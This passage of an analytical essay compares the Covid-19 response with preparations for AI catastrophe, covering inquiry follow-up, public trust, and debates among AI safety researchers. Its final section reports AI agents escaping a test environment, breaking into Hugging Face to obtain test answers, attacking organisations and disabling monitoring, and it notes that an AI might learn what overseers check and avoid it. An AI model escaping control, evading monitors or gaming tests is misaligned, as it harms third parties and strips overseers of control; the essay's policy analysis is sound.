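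The UK government tracks its progress on a public dashboard, the *UK Covid-19 Inquiry Implementation Dashboard* (2025), which shows how many recommendations are open and how many are closed. The count helps reveal delays, but officials could close a recommendation without fixing the problem behind it. The dashboard was due for a redesign in November 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025).

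A campaign group has made an independent assessment. In Covid-19 Bereaved Families for Justice UK's *Why we’ve launched the Covid Inquiry Recommendations Tracker*, published in September 2026, it rates the first 36 recommendations:

| Rating | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| On track | 11 | 31% |
| Moderate progress | 13 | 36% |
| Little progress | 6 | 17% |
| Rejected | 6 | 17% |

The group wants the government to do more, so its ratings are probably strict. It also notes that governments fully implemented only one in five of about 1,400 recommendations from some 30 health inquiries over three decades. The 31% is higher, but a recommendation that is on track can still be far from finished. The rejected recommendations include the inquiry's proposals on leadership, although confused leadership caused some of the worst delays in 2020.

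Nobody can compel the government to carry out the remaining recommendations. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations*, if an institution fails to respond, the inquiry sends it three letters, the last expressing disappointment, and then asks for an explanation that it can publish. The UK's four governments have agreed to report on their progress every May and November. After the inquiry closes, most of the pressure will have to come from Parliament, journalists and bereaved families, and it will probably weaken as the memory of the pandemic fades.

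### Easier or harder?

Scientists are better equipped than they were in 2019. They know that mRNA vaccines work, and regulators know how to assess them quickly. Laboratories can also look for a virus in sewage without relying on individual tests. In 2022 British scientists found poliovirus in London's sewage, and health officials offered boosters to children across the city, although no one was known to have the disease. Sewage monitoring would have helped greatly in February 2020, when scarce testing hid the spread of the coronavirus.

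Governments have not always kept these tools. England ended its national programme for testing sewage for the coronavirus in 2022, and the random infection survey that had tracked the second wave stopped in 2023. The Trump administration proposed cutting the budget of the American sewage-testing programme from $125 million a year to $25 million.

Experienced officials are another asset, but they move on. If one in eight leaves each year, 39% of those who worked on the pandemic in 2020 will still be there after seven years and 7% after twenty. At a 2% annual risk, there is an even chance that the next comparable pandemic is more than 34 years away, when only about 1% would remain. Regular exercises can pass on some of what these officials learned, and Britain held its largest ever pandemic exercise in the autumn of 2025. In the United States, the pandemic office that Congress created in the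 White House in 2022 lost its staff in 2025. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) makes the case for rebuilding that capacity.

Meanwhile, fewer people trust the institutions that would ask for their cooperation:

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Americans with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists (Pew) | 87% (April 2020) | 76% (October 2024) |
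| Americans with a lot of trust in doctors and hospitals (Perlis and colleagues) | 72% (April 2020) | 40% (January 2024) |
| Americans who trust the CDC on vaccines (KFF) | 63% (September 2023) | 47% (January 2026) |
| Britons who almost never trust governments to put the nation first (British Social Attitudes) | 23% (2020) | 45% (2023) |

The pandemic did not cause all of the fall in trust. People rallied behind doctors and governments in 2020, so trust was unusually high when these comparisons begin, and trust in the CDC has fallen partly because Democrats object to Kennedy's changes. But the next government that needs public cooperation will face this distrust regardless of its cause.

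A modest loss of cooperation can turn a shrinking epidemic into a growing one. Suppose that each infected person would infect 2.4 others, and that people who follow the rules cut their contacts by 80%. If 80% of people comply, each infected person infects about 0.9 others and the epidemic shrinks. If only 70% comply, the number is just under 1.1 and the epidemic grows. This calculation is crude, because frightened people may stay at home even if they distrust the government. But trust matters more before deaths become visible, when action is most valuable.

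Many American states have also restricted public health powers. Ohio, for example, no longer lets local health boards quarantine people who are neither ill nor exposed, which rules out a local stay-at-home order. Supporters argue that elected legislators should control such sweeping decisions, and officials' neglect of the harm to schools and jobs supports their argument. But a legislature that needs weeks to agree is too slow for an epidemic that doubles every three days. A better law would let officials act at once and make the order lapse unless legislators renewed it.

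Partisan memories of the pandemic make such compromises harder. In July 2026 Anthony Fauci declined to answer dozens of questions from senators at a Republican-led hearing, invoking his constitutional right not to incriminate himself, as AP's *Fauci repeatedly invokes the Fifth Amendment in a contentious Senate committee hearing* (2026) reports. Senators were entitled to question him about the research his institute had funded. But officials who expect hostile hearings years later have a reason to write less down, and investigators would then lack the records they most need.

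Governments also have less room to borrow. Jones (2026), the minister who presented the British response in March, mentioned the debt the government had built up to cover the pandemic's economic impact. The National Audit Office put the lifetime cost of the UK's measures at £376 billion. Annual interest on that sum would be roughly £1 billion at the ten-year rates of 2020, about 0.3%, and £17 billion at the 4.5% typical of 2025. A government could still borrow in an emergency, but it might hesitate longer before promising to pay people's wages.

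Another respiratory pandemic would probably be easier to detect and vaccinate against than COVID-19, at least in rich countries that keep their laboratories and surveillance running. The response would be harder to govern, especially in the United States, where the federal government has left the WHO and cut vaccine research, and public trust has fallen. The balance of gains and losses is worse for other kinds of catastrophe, because most of the gains are specific to disease and most of the losses are not. For example, mRNA vaccines and sewage samples would not help a government facing a long failure of the electricity grid, but it would still have the same debts and distrustful public.

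## Where does COVID-19 mislead as a guide to AI catastrophe?

Debt and public distrust would weaken a government in an emergency caused by AI as much as in a long blackout. Within months of the pandemic's start, AI risk researchers were looking to it for lessons. Many of them fear misalignment, in which a capable AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. They wanted to know whether governments would act before such a system caused a disaster.

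### Three failures that might recur

Some researchers hope for a slow takeoff, in which AI becomes transformative over years, leaving time to learn from earlier systems. The AI researcher Paul Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a full four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Growth would therefore average about 19% a year for four years before it first reached 100% in one year.

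In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna argues that the extra years of a slow AI takeoff may not help much. Those years should let people learn from experience, act on warning signs and agree in time that the problem is serious. The pandemic offered the same three chances, and most institutions missed them. Officials had dealt with SARS but did not adapt its lessons to a virus that people could spread without symptoms. Western governments had at least a month to buy protective equipment and expand testing while the virus spread in China. In March 2020, people were still comparing COVID-19 to flu.

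Krakovna expects similar mistakes with AI. Fixes for weaker systems may not work on stronger ones, people may dismiss each advance as not real AI, and those who want to act early will seem to be panicking. She concludes that unless institutions improve, a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one. She calls the argument fairly speculative and says the pandemic only slightly changed her view of the risk from AI.

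In a later comment, Krakovna added Britain's delay in locking down against Alpha to the list of failures, along with the travel bans that some countries imposed when Omicron was already spreading inside their borders. But she thought governments had generally reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus, and took this as a sign that they improve with practice. East Asia's preparations after SARS support that view. They also suggest that the countries hurt by an AI disaster would learn the most from it, and that the lessons would help mainly against similar disasters.

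One reader objected that the pandemic was more like a fast takeoff, because the virus appeared suddenly, whereas in a slow takeoff everyone would see AI doing more and more of the world's work. Krakovna replied that the response in 2020 resembles a takeoff over months, but the poor preparation before 2020, despite years of warnings, resembles a slow one. She also doubted that visible economic effects would alarm people, since someone with a helpful household robot might take it as proof that the danger was exaggerated.

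### Shah's three differences

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, agreed that the response to COVID-19 could have been better, but thought AI would be easier to handle. The pandemic created new problems, such as a worldwide shortage of protective equipment, whereas he expected the causes of misalignment to stay much the same as AI systems become more powerful. If so, researchers could develop solutions using weaker systems. Krakovna answered that the shortage was easy to predict. Another reader pointed out that governments had failed even at problems they understood well, and Shah conceded that this weakened his point. A third person suggested that some kinds of misalignment might appear only in very capable systems.

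Shah also noted that most institutions acted in about two months, from mid-January to mid-March 2020. That was too slow for a virus but would be quick enough for a problem that takes years to develop. But he acknowledged that AI may never produce a crisis that forces quick decisions. There may also be less time left now. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from a 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI, quotes current and former employees who see a meaningful risk of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

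Shah's last argument was that AI researchers hope to prevent misalignment, whereas in 2020 governments could only limit a disease that already existed. A fairer comparison would be with governments' earlier efforts to prevent pandemics. Krakovna replied that they could have reduced contact with wild animals and made laboratories safer. Shah accepted that this would lower the risk but said nobody could hope to eliminate pandemics. Shah is right that prevention could achieve more with AI. But the record on preventing pandemics is not encouraging either, since traders in Wuhan were still selling wild animals 16 years after SARS.

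### Soares and the missing ban

In 2021, Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies AI risk, advised effective altruists, who look for the most effective ways to do good, to treat pandemic policy as practice for AI policy. In 2022, he judged that they had achieved "approximately nothing".

He argued that banning gain-of-function research should have been easy, because a pandemic had just killed millions of people and governments paid for much of the research, which only a few scientists wanted. AI would be harder because it has enormous commercial interests behind it and the case for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract. He concluded that governments that could not manage the ban would also fail to handle AI.

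The premise is partly out of date, because in July 2026 the United States barred federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. This is weaker than the worldwide ban Soares had in mind, and in September the physician Céline Gounder, in *Anthropic report* (2026), still counted federal rules on risky research among the gaps in American biosecurity. President Trump's belief that COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory also strongly influenced the policy, so it is weak evidence that governments act on warnings when the cause is uncertain.

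A common reply to Soares is that governments can fail at an easy task and succeed at a harder one. The simple model rules this out because it treats a society's capacity as one number between 0 and 1, so failing a moderate emergency reduces the chance of handling a severe one from 20% to zero. Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance that one general capacity governs both tasks and a 50% chance that they are unrelated. Failing the moderate emergency then reduces the chance of handling the severe one from 20% to 10%, which is still bad news but far from proof that the government will fail.

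Critics also listed successes: the repair of computer systems before the year 2000, the American programme that helped secure Soviet nuclear weapons after the Cold War, and the tracking of asteroids. A defender of Soares answered that AI is harder than any of these, so governments would have to do better than they ever have. These cases also differ from AI in that no large industry stood to lose money if governments succeeded.

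One commenter in the UK had the opposite experience and came away from the pandemic thinking that policy was easy to influence and that too few people were trying. Another, who worked on reforming institutions, said that campaigners normally expect major legislation to take 6 to 10 years. By that standard, Soares gave his verdict early. The American funding ban came roughly five and a half years after he gave his advice, though there is no evidence that the people he advised brought it about.

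### Which way the differences cut

Nobody made money by spreading the coronavirus, but AI companies profit from building more capable systems and can lobby against limits. This makes it harder to act before AI does any harm. Acting afterwards may be easier than it was with COVID-19, because a court can order a company to change how it works.

A dangerous AI system cannot exist unless somebody builds it, and the chance to prevent that is a large advantage. But a government that prevents an AI disaster has no deaths to point to when people ask why it imposed limits.

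Preventing an AI catastrophe would also require fewer people to cooperate. Lockdowns and contact tracing needed millions, whereas only a handful of companies build the most capable AI systems. Those companies depend on a few chip suppliers, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. But an epidemic can shrink even if a fifth of the population ignores the rules, while a single developer that ignores a limit on AI might be enough to cause a catastrophe. If each developer independently has a 95% chance of complying, the chance that all of them comply is 77% with 5 developers, 36% with 20 and 8% with 50. Controls on chips would help keep the number of developers small, while cheaper training methods would raise it.

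Nuclear weapons also depend on scarce materials, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, has pointed out that they do not produce wealth. AI might earn more money with every improvement until it passes a danger point that nobody can identify in advance.

Scarce tests hid the coronavirus in February 2020, but the virus evolved without foresight and had done nothing to cause the shortage. A capable AI system might work out what its overseers are checking and avoid it. This is already a practical concern with AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human direction. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), the state's lawsuit cites OpenAI's report of finding agents inside the company that could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

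The harm from AI might also be irreversible. *How humanity would respond to slow takeoff*, a forum post looking back on the pandemic, predicts a middling response to AI, with partial fixes and no ban. Most of humanity survived a middling response to COVID-19, but one commenter asks what happens if a middling response to AI still ends in extinction.

Irreversible harm strengthens the case for acting on a small risk. The earlier threshold for acting, C/(C + L), was just under 5%, with the loss from acting needlessly (C) at 1 and the extra loss from waiting (L) at 20. If L is 1,000, the threshold falls to 0.1%. But precautions against AI could also do great harm, for example by delaying medical advances for years. If C is therefore 50 and L is still 1,000, the threshold returns to just under 5%. Precautions can also be hard to reverse. The Brownstone Institute's *How a Techno-Optimist Became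 a Grave Skeptic* warns that rules made in a panic may become permanent, and that governments' record on COVID-19 gives little reason to trust them to correct mistakes.

There is no settled science of AI danger and no agreed way to measure it. In March 2020, epidemiologists disagreed about whether each case infected two other people or nearly four, and that was enough to mislead a government. *Regulate or die!* (Honigsbaum, 2026) reports expert estimates of the chance that AI exterminates humanity ranging from 1% to 50%. A government that acted only when the risk exceeded 5% would wait if it believed the lowest estimate and act if it believed the highest. Epidemiologists could also settle much of their disagreement within weeks by counting deaths, but nobody could revise an estimate of extinction risk after an extinction.

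The two clear advantages are that people can prevent the danger and that few developers are involved. Both are greatest before anyone builds a dangerous system or copies of it spread, but that is also when the danger is hardest to measure and there is the least visible harm to persuade people with.

### Pandemic memories in the AI debate

In *Something big is happening in AI*, published in February 2026, the AI entrepreneur Matt Shumer (2026) asked readers to remember February 2020, when stockpiling toilet paper seemed eccentric. He wrote that AI was now in the "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger than COVID-19. He was writing about work, and described software that AI could build and test without his help. He advised readers to learn the tools and save money.

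RealClearWorld's *Stop the AI Panic* (2026) complains that the only way he describes AI causing harm is by replacing jobs. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in a reply that also begins *Something big is happening in AI*, object that opening with a pandemic is bound to frighten people, and that panic was not the right response even to COVID-19. They work with the Abundance Institute, which favours few restrictions on AI, and they stress what ordinary people can do with the technology.

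The critics are right that the comparison adds little. Many warnings sound overblown, and most of them are, as the warnings about swine flu were in 1976. Evidence from Wuhan and northern Italy justified alarm in February 2020. Shumer's evidence comes from his daily work and would be just as strong without the comparison to the pandemic. It supports his claim that many jobs will change quickly, but has little bearing on catastrophe.

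In September 2026 a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned that AI could wipe out humanity. Opponents of new AI rules then cited the pandemic in their support. The Patriot Post's *AI Panic & COVID* (2026), by the conservative columnist Gary Bauer, asks whether the alarm is "this election year's COVID" and accuses Democratic governors of using the virus as an excuse for lockdowns, though Republican governors in Ohio and Florida also ordered people to stay at home. Bauer's better argument, which doesn't depend on COVID-19, is that China is six to nine months behind and would gain if America stopped developing AI. Each country may prefer to continue whatever the other does, as with the export bans of 2020.

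Strom (2026), in *The AI Doom Is Y2K, Climate Change, and COVID*, suggests that someone planned the panic but admits he has no direct proof. The Spectator Australia's *No sacred cows* mocks the idea that only experts can oversee AI, given their record on the pandemic. That record is mixed, since the response was slow but the vaccines came fast, so it is a better reason to check experts' claims than to ignore them.

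*AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists pandemic forecasts among panics that proved wrong. It contrasts a 2019 prediction that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions with COVID-19's toll of 7 million. But that figure counts only confirmed deaths, and by the WHO's estimate of excess deaths, the prediction was roughly right.

Lind (2026) makes a more careful case in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, arguing that existing laws, with some changes, are enough. He notes that both Trump and Lina Khan, a leading critic of large technology companies, have said that existing law applies to AI. However, Khan wrote that officials should pursue new efforts as well as enforce existing laws. Existing law also works mostly by punishing people after they cause harm, which is of little use if the harm is irreversible.

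The virologist Angela Rasmussen uses the same history to argue for more regulation. Her *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons* (2026) contrasts the many rules virology laboratories must follow with AI companies' failures of containment.

### After the July intrusion

Rasmussen was writing after two such failures. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the lawsuit as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said that the agents had apparently broken in to get the answers to a cybersecurity test, and that they had accessed five customer datasets. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had attacked three organisations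 during testing. The known harm was small, so these incidents fit the definition of a warning shot.

The table counts days from 21 July, when OpenAI announced the intrusion.

| Response | Date (2026) | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI publishes a report | 26 August | 36 |
| California serves a subpoena | 30 September | 71 |
| EU's requests for information become public | 14 October | 85 |
| California sues | 16 November | 118 |
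| Formal EU investigations | Possible from December | 136 or more |

Four months is quick for a lawsuit of this kind, and much faster than the six years it took to restrict gain-of-function research after COVID-19 appeared. But four months would be very slow if AI incidents were increasing as fast as infections were in March 2020, and nobody outside the companies can tell how fast incidents are increasing. According to the lawsuit, OpenAI told California's investigators that it had lost control of agents during tests more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Governments had a similar problem in early 2020 because they lacked the tests to count infections, but AI companies have records that a law could require them to hand over.

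The California Attorney General calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and says that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. Boone reports that OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that the company had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. Strom, who opposes new rules, blames a defective test environment rather than a rogue AI. If the Attorney General and Strom are right, ordinary negligence explains the intrusion, and existing law can deal with at least part of the problem.

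The penalties may not deter much. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, which would total $400,000 if a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents. The court could count many more, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

European officials asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information because they found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The officials were still reading the replies in early December, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act applies, because it exempts research and both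 incidents happened during tests. The Commission might still argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research.

The United States had begun to control releases before the July intrusion. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* says an executive order of 2 June required a 30-day security review before the release of the most powerful models. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* says the order asked companies to share models in advance, and its later *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* calls the testing framework voluntary. Whether mandatory or voluntary, a review before public release would have come too late to stop agents that escaped from a company's internal tests. Britain made a similar mistake before COVID-19, when it prepared for influenza and then faced a coronavirus.

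The government finalised the framework in August but has not published it. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the large AI companies have seen it, but most open-source developers have not. In November the administration refused to release key documents, despite an earlier agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). That month PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) revealed that staff at the government's AI testing centre, which is meant to be independent, were reporting informally to the White House. Some details may be secret for good reasons, since they could help attackers. But no outsider can check the AI reviews the way volunteers checked the CDC's count of coronavirus tests, when they caught an error by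 comparing its figures with the states' own.
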